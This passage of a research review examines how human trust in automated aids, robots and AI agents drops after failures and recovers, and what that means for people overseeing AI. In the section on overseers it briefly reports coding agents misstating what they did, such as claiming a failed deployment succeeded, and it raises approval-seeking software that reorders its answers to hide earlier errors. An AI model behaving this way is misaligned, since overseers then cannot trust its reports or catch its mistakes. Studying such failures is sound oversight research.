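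Recovery from the long drop is different. The next table shows the same average learner after the aid returns to 90 percent, using the average effect of each ship instead of a particular sequence of successes and failures.

| Ships since reliability returned | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
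| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The reported estimate jumps up once the fast estimate has moved far enough from the slow one, drops back as the slow one catches up, and then climbs gradually. Real people may not follow this exact path, because learning rates and thresholds vary and real outcomes arrive in an irregular order. But the slow estimate explains how the bad period could have the lasting effect that Hutchinson and colleagues found, even though people still reacted strongly to the latest outcome.

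The Beta learner would have recovered much more slowly. Starting from Beta(1, 1), its estimate would be 0.60 at the end of the drop and only 0.75 after the last ship, because the 28 failures from the bad period would keep their full weight. Keeping that weight is right for an aid that cannot change, which was not the case here. Whether a reaction is sound therefore depends on what people have reason to believe about the system as well as on its record of successes and failures.

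The students' sensitivity to the latest outcome was not ideal for this task. Each block of ships contained a fixed number of failures, so a success made another success slightly less likely. But most people would not expect such a schedule, and in settings where faults persist for a while, recent performance is a good guide to future performance.

These results show that a model without extra weight for failures can describe people's estimates quite well. They don't rule out a bias, because Strickland et al. did not compare it with a model that has separate learning rates for successes and failures. The slider also returned to 50 percent before every judgement, which may have pulled estimates towards the middle and made people look slower to learn than they were.

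### Successes can count for more

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) estimated separate learning rates for an AI's successes and failures, and found that the rate for failures was not always larger. In the experiment, 200 people watched moving dots for one second, then saw which of two colours an AI judged to have more dots and how confident it was. They predicted whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

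The AI was right half the time in every condition. An unbiased learner whose estimate is 50 percent adjusts it equally after successes and failures, so this design largely removes the asymmetry that comes from expecting success. The conditions differed in how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. An overconfident AI typically reported nearly 90 percent confidence when it was right and 50 percent when it was wrong. An underconfident one typically reported 50 percent when it was right and just over 10 percent when it was wrong.

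Li and Steyvers modelled two things that people might learn. Baseline trust was the general tendency to believe the AI whatever confidence it gave, and sensitivity was how strongly the AI's confidence affected people's predictions. Each changed in proportion to the prediction error, with separate learning rates for trials when the AI was right and trials when it was wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
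|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust, overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Baseline trust, underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity, overconfident AI | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity, underconfident AI | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Failures affected baseline trust more than successes when the AI was overconfident, but successes had more than three times the effect of failures when it was underconfident. The learning rates for successes and failures were closer when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy reasonably well. A fixed tendency to give failures more weight cannot produce this pattern. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the AI, such as a mistake made with high confidence.

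The learning rates come from a fitted model, however, and in both conditions the larger rate for baseline trust was in the direction people's trust had to move. The rates may partly reflect how far trust moved in total, rather than how much weight people gave each outcome. The participants also made predictions worth one cent each, which is very different from depending on a machine. The experiment is good evidence that any extra weight people give to failures varies with the situation, but weaker evidence that they set it at the ideal level.

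### How much people differ

Averages hide large differences between people. When reliability dropped to 30 percent, no single model was best for more than 22 percent of the students with a clear result, even though the two-kernel rule had clearly the best total score in Strickland et al.'s analysis. When reliability dropped only to 70 percent, 47 percent of the students with a clear result appeared not to have learned at all. The model with unchanging reliability described no more than 9 percent in any condition.

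Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by average trust and by how well the model predicted their ratings, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" had trust that followed the drones' performance and then settled, "oscillators" had ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" gave low ratings throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who used a less accurate threat detector, which was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. The average weights differed greatly between the types.

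| Type | People | Success weight | Failure weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Across all participants, failures had a larger average weight than successes, as in the earlier drone experiment, but only because of the 25 disbelievers, who hardly trusted the aid at all. Without them, the average weight would be about 1.9 for successes and about 1.6 for failures. Most people in this experiment were therefore no more sensitive to failures than an unbiased learner, and a minority can produce an average that looks like a general human bias.

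The disbelievers' ratings were almost as predictable as those of the Bayesian decision makers, so the label "Bayesian" here means little more than trusting the detector reasonably well and changing one's mind in an orderly way. The disbelievers' low ratings went with more checking. They looked at the photographs themselves in 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for the Bayesian decision makers. The two groups detected threats about equally well, but the disbelievers scored worse overall because checking took time away from steering.

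Other researchers have grouped people differently. According to Chung and Yang, McMahon and colleagues distinguished "followers" from "preservers", who trusted a robot less and were less likely to take its recommendations. Liu and colleagues separated "confident" from "skeptical" people in a driving task. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after failures and regained more of it.

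Knowing someone's type before they start work would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from seven personal characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and the expectation that automation would improve performance. Their prediction was right for 70 percent of the people they tested it on. But 91 of the 130 participants, also 70 percent, were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone should do about as well. The prediction could still be useful if it identifies disbelievers and oscillators, which guessing one type for everyone would always miss.

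### An experiment that would separate bias from sound learning

Researchers could test for a bias by measuring reactions to failure at several levels of expected reliability, including some at or below 50 percent. The ship task would suit this because it had six possible classifications, so an aid that was right half the time would still be far better than guessing.

Four groups could each work with an aid of constant reliability and be told that its reliability would not change. After each ship, participants would estimate the probability that the next classification would be correct, and the researchers would pay them for accuracy. After 40 ships, half of each group would see the aid fail and the other half would see it succeed. The researchers would then divide the average fall in the estimates after the failure by the average rise after the success. The table shows the expected ratio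 if participants' estimates have reached the true reliability by then. If they have not, the researchers can calculate the expected ratio from the estimates themselves.

| Aid's reliability | No bias | Learning rate twice as high for failures | Fixed loss three times the fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 3 |

The group whose aid is 50 percent reliable would be the most informative, because an unbiased learner in that group should react equally to a success and a failure. Most existing experiments use reliable aids, and with those even an unbiased learner reacts much more strongly to a failure than to a success. At 70 percent reliability, the ratio of the two reactions would have to be measured very precisely to distinguish bias from unbiased learning.

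Participants should also rate their trust after giving each probability. If a failure lowered their trust sharply but changed their estimate only as much as it should, the asymmetry would be in how they feel about the aid rather than what they have learned about it. The researchers could also vary the penalty for following wrong advice. A larger penalty is a good reason to rely on the aid less, but not to think it fails more often.

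Another version could warn participants that the aid's reliability might change. A rational learner should then react more strongly to any surprising run of outcomes, including a run of successes from a poor aid. If only failures had a larger effect, that would suggest a bias.

Researchers could run a first test on the public data from the ship experiments, which include long periods at 30, 50 and 90 percent reliability and a probability estimate after every ship. They would refit the two-kernel rule with separate learning rates for successes and failures, and check whether the extra rates improve the fit.

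## What makes the loss of trust larger or the recovery slower?

Even an unbiased learner loses more trust when a reliable system fails than it gains when the system succeeds, but that does not explain why some failures reduce trust far more than others. Experiments have tested whether trust depends on how serious the consequences are, whether the failure comes at the end of the work and whether people find the task easy. They have also tested the effects of expecting perfection, having seen the system fail before, and receiving an apology or explanation from the system afterwards. Most of these experiments measured trust but not checking or detection, so they do not show whether people also became better at catching the next failure.

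### When the failure comes and how serious it is

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed each of 364 people 14 images that an AI system had labelled. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. After each image, they said whether they agreed with the label and then learned the right answer. For most participants, the system raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last or a random one in between. For the rest, it made no mistakes. Beforehand, another 117 people had rated the possible errors as severe or not. Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

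| Kind of error | On the first image | At a random point | On the last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The researchers assigned a severity to every participant, including those who saw no error, so the two figures in the last column should differ only by chance. Minor errors left trust close to the average of those two figures, 3.33, regardless of when the errors occurred, while severe errors left it about 0.3 to 0.6 points lower.

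Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, but the evidence that timing mattered is weaker than this suggests. Trust was 0.26 points lower after a severe error at the end than after one at the start. With about 45 people in each group, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from zero to half a point. In the military scenario, a severe error at the end left trust significantly lower than a minor error or no error. Freel and colleagues do not list the comparison with a severe error at the start, which would isolate timing, among their significant results.

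Even if the gap is real, a late error may not do more damage than an early one. People who saw the error first saw 13 correct labels between the error and the trust rating, while people who saw it last saw none in between. The averages would fit if a severe error always lowered trust by 0.61 points and 13 correct labels restored about 43 percent of that loss. They would fit equally well if the late error was a bigger shock because it followed 13 correct labels, and people hardly recovered from the early one. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed a rating immediately after the early error as well.

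People who learn by the delta rule give more weight to recent outcomes, so they would trust the system less after a late error than after an early one. A real difference between the two therefore wouldn't have to mean that people are especially sensitive to late failures.

Other experiments on timing have had conflicting results. According to Freel and colleagues, Luebbers and colleagues found that a robot lost the most trust when it failed at the end of a task, but they too measured trust after the experiment. Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more harm at the beginning. If their participants also gave their ratings at the end, a lack of time to recover cannot explain that result, because trust has the most time to recover after an early error. Ebinger and colleagues compared drivers' ratings just before and just after a swerve and found no reliable difference between early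 and late failures. There is no good evidence that the same failure reduces trust more at one point than at another.

The effect of severity is more convincing, and it held up when Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no error (p = 0.043). Some of it may come from the wording of the feedback. In the researchers' example message, the error was described as "a very minor misclassification", so participants may not have judged the seriousness entirely for themselves. The trust questionnaire also included questions about risk and the need for caution. Someone who still thinks the system is right 13 times out of 14 has good reason to be more cautious if the one error could kill people. A lower rating after a severe error is therefore not necessarily an overreaction, and the same applies to Yang and colleagues' finding that wrong advice reduced trust more when people had followed it.

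Freel and colleagues also conclude that people are less forgiving in a military setting, but their test found no evidence that the pattern differed between the military and social media scenarios (p = 0.58). A severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military scenario and 0.55 points in the social media scenario, and only the military drop was significant.

The researchers asked participants on every image whether they agreed with the label, but analysed only trust, not checking. The experiment also could not have shown whether an early error improved later detection, because no session contained a second error.

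### Failures on easy tasks

People also seem to lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they could easily have done themselves. In two experiments, people searched for targets with the help of an imperfect automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some people and on difficult trials for others. The second compared an aid that failed only on difficult trials with aids that also either missed targets or gave false alarms on easy ones. In both, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult trials and disagreed with it more often.

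Here the failure changed both trust and reliance, but the change in reliance did not help. In the first experiment, the aid that failed on easy trials missed no targets on the difficult ones, so people who disagreed with it there were rejecting its advice where they most needed help. Disagreeing with an aid also differs from verifying its advice, and it improves performance only if the person has better information than the aid.

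The reasoning behind this distrust is sensible when the same things are difficult for people and machines, because an aid that misses an obvious target will then probably miss a well-hidden one too. It fails when the machine's weaknesses differ from the person's, as they did by design in the first experiment.

Errors on easy trials are also easier to notice. If nobody points out the errors, an aid that fails on easy trials will look worse than an equally reliable aid that fails on hard ones, even to someone who gives every error they notice the same weight. The failures that reduce an operator's trust most may therefore be ones they would have caught anyway, while failures they cannot catch do not reduce it.

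### Expecting a machine to be perfect

Some people expect machines to be almost free of error, a belief that psychologists call the perfect automation schema. One part of it is all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works perfectly or is no good.

High expectations and all-or-none thinking should affect trust differently. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimated reliability of 0.80 by 0.08 and an estimate of 0.99 by 0.099, which is only about a quarter more. It then takes 4 successes to return to 0.80 but 23 to return to 0.99. High expectations should therefore delay full recovery more than they deepen the loss. All-or-none thinking is more like a very high learning rate for failures, because one failure is enough to change the operator's judgment of the machine from "works" to "doesn't work".

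Alarcon (2021) studied such beliefs with an investment game in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force. In each of five rounds, the participant lent between one and seven dollars to a partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then paid money back. The researchers presented the partner as either a human or a robot, but had recorded its behaviour in advance. It kept its promises in the first two rounds, returned only half of the loan in the third and fourth, and behaved well again in the fifth. Depending on the version, the partner ran into buildings and missed boxes, performed well but kept most of the money, or collected boxes that paid only itself.

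Among people who played online with a robot, those more inclined to all-or-none thinking lowered their ratings of its benevolence (having the other person's interests at heart) more steeply after the bad rounds. The schema is about performance, so we would expect a clearer effect on ratings of the robot's ability. The report is inconsistent on this point, because its results section mentions only benevolence and its conclusions add ability. The experiment therefore gives the theory some support, but no clear evidence of an effect on ability ratings, which matters most to the theory.

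Alarcon's experiments give mixed evidence on whether people punish a robot more than a human for the same failure, as they would if they demanded perfection of machines in particular. In the laboratory, ratings of the robot fell further than ratings of the human when the partner played badly or collected boxes for itself, but in the online experiment, overall ratings of the human fell further. People in the laboratory also lent less after the bad rounds, by about the same amount whether they thought the partner was a human or a robot. They could watch the partner's progress through the maze from above, but the researchers did not measure how closely they watched.

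### Repeated and varied failures

People might lose more trust in a machine that makes three different mistakes than in one that repeats the same mistake three times, because varied mistakes could suggest that the whole machine is unreliable rather than one part of it. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested this in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* with 54 people who each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed on the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick up a piece and carried on as if holding it. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

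Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. Whether later failures were similar or varied made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.36). People who saw varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure than people who saw similar ones, but this difference had disappeared by the third. The paper's abstract overstates these results by saying that similar failures reduced both trust and perceived intelligence by less. However, only six people saw each kind of failure repeated, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

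Trust was also about the same after the third failure as after the second, but the third failure may still have lowered it. Participants did not rate the robot after the faultless third and fifth puzzles, so their trust may have stayed low throughout, or it may have recovered after each of those puzzles and dropped again at the next failure.

Trust after a failure also depended on the failure before it. People regarded freezing as less serious than the other two failures, and trust was lower after a failure that followed a freeze than after one that followed a more serious failure. This is consistent with a prediction-error explanation, since someone who has just seen a serious failure expects less of the robot. The betting experiment with the robot arm found only weak evidence that the kind of failure mattered, but it covered only first failures and so could not test the effect of order.

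People can also become much less willing to give a robot another chance even when their average trust falls only slightly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks from a building site. The robot fetched foam blocks in the first task and counted the bricks left in storage in the second. It succeeded once and failed once at each, and after each failure it displayed a sad face and played an apology. After the first task, 90 percent of participants would have given it another chance at a similar task, but after the second, only 63 percent would. Average trust fell only from 65.2 to 61.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Several people who refused pointed out that the robot had made two errors in two simple tasks.

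Apologies and other attempts to repair trust may also become less effective after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2023) found that no repair strategy fully restored trust after a robot had failed three times. Full restoration is a demanding standard, however, because an unbiased learner who has seen three failures should judge the robot less reliable than before, unless there is good evidence that someone has fixed it.

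### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust may rise after a failure because the operator received an apology, time passed or the system worked properly again. To isolate the effect of the apology, researchers have to compare people who receive it with others who wait just as long and see the same events but receive no apology.

Naderi and colleagues had no such comparison. In the block-fetching task, average trust was 65.3 before people worked with the robot, 76.5 after it succeeded, 57.0 after it failed and 65.6 after it apologised and asked for a second chance. The final rise recovered only 44 percent of the 19.5 points lost, but it returned trust to its initial level. In the counting task, trust recovered 38 percent of the loss.

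The robot did not succeed at anything between the failure and the apology, so new successes cannot explain the recovery. But everyone received the apology, and some of the rise may have come from the first annoyance wearing off. In Ebinger and colleagues' study, drivers were already regaining trust ten seconds after the car's second swerve, without any apology.

The trust questionnaire may also exaggerate the apology's effect, because it covered whether the robot was friendly, pleasant and good at communicating as well as whether it was reliable. In the block-fetching task, ratings of these social qualities recovered to the high 70s, above their level before the experiment, while ratings of competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. An apology can therefore raise a trust score by making a robot seem nicer, with less effect on whether people think it can do the job.

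*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations for the same failure. Forty-four students followed a virtual guide, meant to steer them around explosives, through two simulated military missions. The guide was a robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the rest. In each mission, a charge went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. The guide later said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Every student heard one explanation in each mission. They rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity (whether it acted on acceptable principles) on a scale from 1 to 5.

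| Explanation and quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

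What the guide said clearly affected benevolence ratings, which ended 1.1 points higher after one explanation than after the other. The passage of time cannot explain this difference, because both groups gave their ratings at the same points in the mission. Ability ratings recovered by similar amounts after both explanations, and Kox and colleagues had no group that heard no explanation. The recovery in ability ratings may therefore have come from something the two missions shared, such as a further stretch of walking without an explosion or the guide's admission that it had put the student in danger. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human, which is further evidence against a general tendency to judge machines more harshly.

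The puzzle experiment did compare apologies with silence. Each participant saw three reactions, one per failure. The robot either carried on without comment, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake and apologised for it. When it named the mistake, it also corrected any missing or misplaced piece. After a missing or misplaced piece, both kinds of apology led to clearly higher trust than silence, with no reliable difference between them. When the robot froze, an apology made no reliable difference to trust.

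The most useful comparison is between silence and the vague apology, because the robot corrected nothing in either case. The comparison is good evidence that a message can raise trust without a repair or a new success. However, the apology also asked participants to fix anything that needed fixing, and several said that the silent robot had left them unsure what to do. The apology also gave participants real information about the robot, because Tabatabaei and colleagues had told them that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes. A robot that notices its mistakes is more dependable than one that doesn't, so participants had good reason to trust it more.

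A robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did in a study by Karli and colleagues, as reported by Tabatabaei and colleagues. But Nesset and colleagues found that if the robot failed again after such a promise, trust fell further than if it had not responded to the first failure at all.

### Trust that returns without better reliability

None of these repair experiments measured how closely people checked the robot after an apology or explanation, or whether they would have caught its next mistake. The students in Kox and colleagues' experiment could not act on their distrust because they had to stay close to the guide. Naderi and colleagues asked about giving the robot another chance, which is closer to reliance, but they asked only after the apology, so the answers do not show what the apology changed.

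An apology is evidence of better reliability only if a repaired system is more likely to produce it than an unrepaired one. A scripted apology that plays after every failure gives no information about whether the next attempt will succeed. If it restores trust anyway, people may give up caution that the failure had justified. In the invented example of the diagnostic aid, an operator who stopped making the six worthwhile checks because of an apology would lose an average of 12 minutes per shift.

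The weak-sensor explanation shows how this could happen. A sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss others like it, and the robot guide did not say that anyone had replaced the sensor. Yet the students rated the guide's ability higher after hearing the explanation than they had just after the explosion. Some seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide, although that does not make the robot any safer to follow. The students would have done better to take the explanation as a reason to look out for explosives themselves.

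The order of a system's answers could also raise trust without improving reliability. Freel and colleagues warn that designers, or software trained to win users' approval, might place the most accurate answers at the end of a session so that people forget earlier mistakes. This could happen even if no one intends to deceive users, but the researchers did not test it, and their evidence on timing is weak.

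Restored trust does not always reduce checking. The students in the spacecraft simulation kept checking closely while a run of correct diagnoses restored some of their trust. An apology might have a different effect.

The same simulation could test whether an apology is safe. All the students would receive a wrong diagnosis early in the session, and half would then see an apology on the screen, while the aid stayed as reliable as before. The researchers would compare the two groups' trust, the number of readings they opened and how many students followed the next wrong diagnosis. If the apology raised trust but left the other two measures unchanged, it would be harmless. If students who saw it opened fewer readings and more of them followed the next wrong diagnosis, it would have repaired trust but reduced safety.

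## What follows for people who oversee AI systems after a visible error?

Most of the experiments so far gave people one system, a stream of similar cases and some way of finding out that the system had failed. People who oversee AI at work often have none of these. They include doctors who weigh an AI system's diagnosis against their own, and developers who approve the work of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for them.

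People who oversee AI systems often get feedback late or not at all. In the spacecraft simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, but a chatbot has no such light. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79 percent of the AI failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed and said nothing, so the share of failures that users missed could be lower. Organisations miss failures too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 publicly documented AI incidents, and in 19 of them no monitoring alert went off. People discovered these through audits, manual reviews or users' complaints. The collection can't include incidents that nobody discovered, so the true share without an alert is probably higher.

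Fluent output also makes errors harder to see. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 23 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported what it had done, for example by saying that a failed deployment had succeeded.

Errors also tend to cluster. After a session with such an episode, the next session on the same project had one 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. Differences between projects could produce this pattern even if one failure doesn't lead to another. If half of all projects had trouble in 60 percent of their sessions and the other half in 20 percent, with each session independent of the last, the two figures would be 50 and 33 percent. Developers who have just caught an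 error may also look harder for the next one. If some projects are harder for the agent, a developer who catches an error has good reason to check that project more closely but much less reason to distrust the agent on other projects.

A model update can make an overseer's experience out of date. The episodes that Tang and colleagues counted became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving broken instructions or misreported work grew as the share involving faulty code fell. A developer who had learned to look mainly for bugs would have been checking for a smaller share of the problems a year later.

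A single agent may also be much better at some tasks than at others. Suppose it succeeds at 80 percent of tasks of one kind and 25 percent of another. If successes were independent, it would get five in a row about 33 percent of the time on the first kind and about 0.1 percent of the time on the second. The run of successes that sets up a first-failure effect would therefore be common on the first kind of task and very rare on the second.

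### How trust can grow on missed errors

An invented example shows how missing feedback affects an overseer's judgment. An AI system produces 100 outputs a week, 10 percent of them wrong, and the overseer notices 30 percent of the errors. On average, the first error they notice is the system's 3.3rd (1 ÷ 0.3), and about one overseer in six would miss at least the first five. After noticing an alarming error in the first week, the overseer checks more closely and notices 60 percent of errors in the second week. By the third week, checking has lapsed again.

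| Week | Share of errors noticed | Errors made | Errors noticed | Errors missed | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3% |
| 2 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6% |
| 3 | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3% |

Only the overseer's checking has changed, but the system seems to get twice as bad and then recover. If trust depends on the errors the overseer notices, it will be lowest in the second week, when the fewest errors get through, and rise again in the third, when seven errors go unnoticed.

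Changes in how many errors the overseer notices can also hide real changes in the error rate. If an update halves the error rate from 10 to 5 percent just as the overseer goes from noticing 30 percent of errors to noticing 60 percent, the apparent rate stays at 3 percent and the update seems to have had no effect. If the error rate instead doubles from 10 to 20 percent as checking lapses and the share of errors noticed falls from 60 to 30 percent, the apparent rate stays at 6 percent and the system seems no worse.

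Overseers cannot work out what share of errors they notice from the noticed errors alone, because that share also depends on how many they missed. If they knew that they noticed 30 percent, they could divide the apparent error rate by 0.3 to get the true rate. No experiment seems to have followed this whole cycle, but Foroughi and colleagues' search task showed one part of it: trust rose among people who had missed the automation's failures.

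### How far reliability must fall before people report it

An overseer may also face a system that slowly or silently gets worse without a single alarming mistake. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 screens. They then inspected 100 more, while the aid's reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. They pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

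After 100 screens, a reliability loss of 4.6 points gave an even chance of a report if the aid had started at 90 percent, as did a loss of 2.5 points if it had started at 75 percent. Tan and colleagues estimate from their model that after only 20 screens the losses would have to be about 16 and 18 points, respectively, although these are well beyond the losses they tested.

Based on the model's coefficients, a good record does not appear to have made people less able to detect a decline. The coefficients imply the following chances that a typical participant would have reported a decline by the end of the 100 screens.

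| Actual loss of reliability | Aid that started at 90% | Aid that started at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 31% |
| 5 points | 55% | 68% |
| 10 points | 94% | 91% |

People with the less accurate aid were much more likely to report a decline that had not happened. They were more willing to report a decline but worse at telling a 5-point loss in accuracy from no loss. Their difficulty telling the two apart makes sense, because a fall from 90 to 85 percent increases the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75 to 70 percent increases it by only a fifth.

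The task would have been hard even with perfect attention. If errors came at random, someone who counted every error the better aid made and reported a decline when there were 15 or more in 100 outputs would detect a 5-point loss 54 percent of the time and give a false report 7 percent of the time. The participants did about as well. The comparison is rough because they could press the button at any point, but it suggests that 100 outputs contain too little information to reveal a modest decline reliably.

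Overseers at work will probably do worse than these participants, who had just learned the aid's normal reliability, knew that it might fall and had little else to do. An overseer who misses 70 percent of errors also has far fewer to count when judging the system's reliability.

### Following AI advice after earlier errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that much of the evidence on how people react to AI errors comes from simple tools. In 2023, for instance, Dhuliawala and colleagues tracked how trust recovered after a system gave wrong multiple-choice recommendations on maths and trivia questions. Newer experiments use chatbots that can argue for their answers.

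Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the chatbot was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure about. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students in each group of roughly 40 to 60 gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

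| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The left-hand column covers the chatbot's first failure, and the right-hand column covers its fifth. With feedback, students made commission errors less than a third as often on the fifth failure as on the first. Without feedback, four earlier failures did not protect students from these errors, and the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. This agrees with the evidence from older kinds of automation that people learn only from failures they notice.

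Feedback also had a drawback. It reduced the share of students who followed a chatbot with a bad record by 27 percentage points, but increased the share who followed one with a good record by 29 points. Knowing that a system has been reliable makes people more likely to accept its occasional wrong advice.

Feedback protected students less when they were unsure of their own answer. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students had little confidence in their answer to the last question. Among those who had learned that the chatbot was wrong four times in a row, 61 percent still adopted its answer, compared with 89 percent of those who got no feedback. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have changed their answer by chance. The students without feedback thought the chatbot was wrong more often than students with an accurate one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point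 scale), so they had some suspicion of it but still followed its advice.

These students saw either no errors or an unbroken series of them. In a dataset from *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), the AI's advice became worse partway through. People chose a chess move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the advice was right 80 percent of the time for the first 20 trials and 20 percent for the last ten. The share of good final moves fell from 70 percent in the ten trials before the change to 21 percent in the first five after it, then rose to 33 percent in the next five. People's first choices, made without the AI, did not get noticeably worse. The decline therefore came from how they used the advice, and they had begun to correct this within ten trials.

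Only 8 percent of the group recovered to at least 90 percent of their earlier performance, but this is a harsh test because their earlier performance had benefited from the AI's good advice. Someone who immediately realized that the AI had become useless and ignored it would still have done only as well as they could alone.

### What users of AI agents do after failures

In field data, developers routinely have trouble with coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back against its work in another 45.7 percent, by correcting it, rejecting its output or reporting a failure. Most people who work with these agents must therefore have seen their first visible failure long ago, so it is more useful to ask whether repeated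 failures keep them careful.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how checking changes over time. It followed 400 people who reviewed coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of requests sent back for changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 per review between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over the same period, the approval rate for human programmers' pull requests fell among the same pool of reviewers.

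Yu and colleagues think reviewers were becoming habituated, because those whose approvals rose most also tended to comment less. But better code could explain both changes, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. Although approvals rose on average, 28 percent of reviewers became less approving.

Yu and colleagues did not look at what reviewers did after a change they had approved turned out to be faulty. Researchers could find such changes by searching the project histories for ones that developers later reversed. They could then compare the reviewer's first 20 reviews after the reversal with the 20 before it, and with those of colleagues who had approved nothing faulty. This would show how long professional reviewers stay more careful after a real failure.

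Surveys address the question more directly, but with weaker methods. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they let an agent perform actions, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely at its request. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also tire of approval requests; hearing about incidents surely does not make people careless. However, the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The result gives no sign that knowing about failures makes developers check more.

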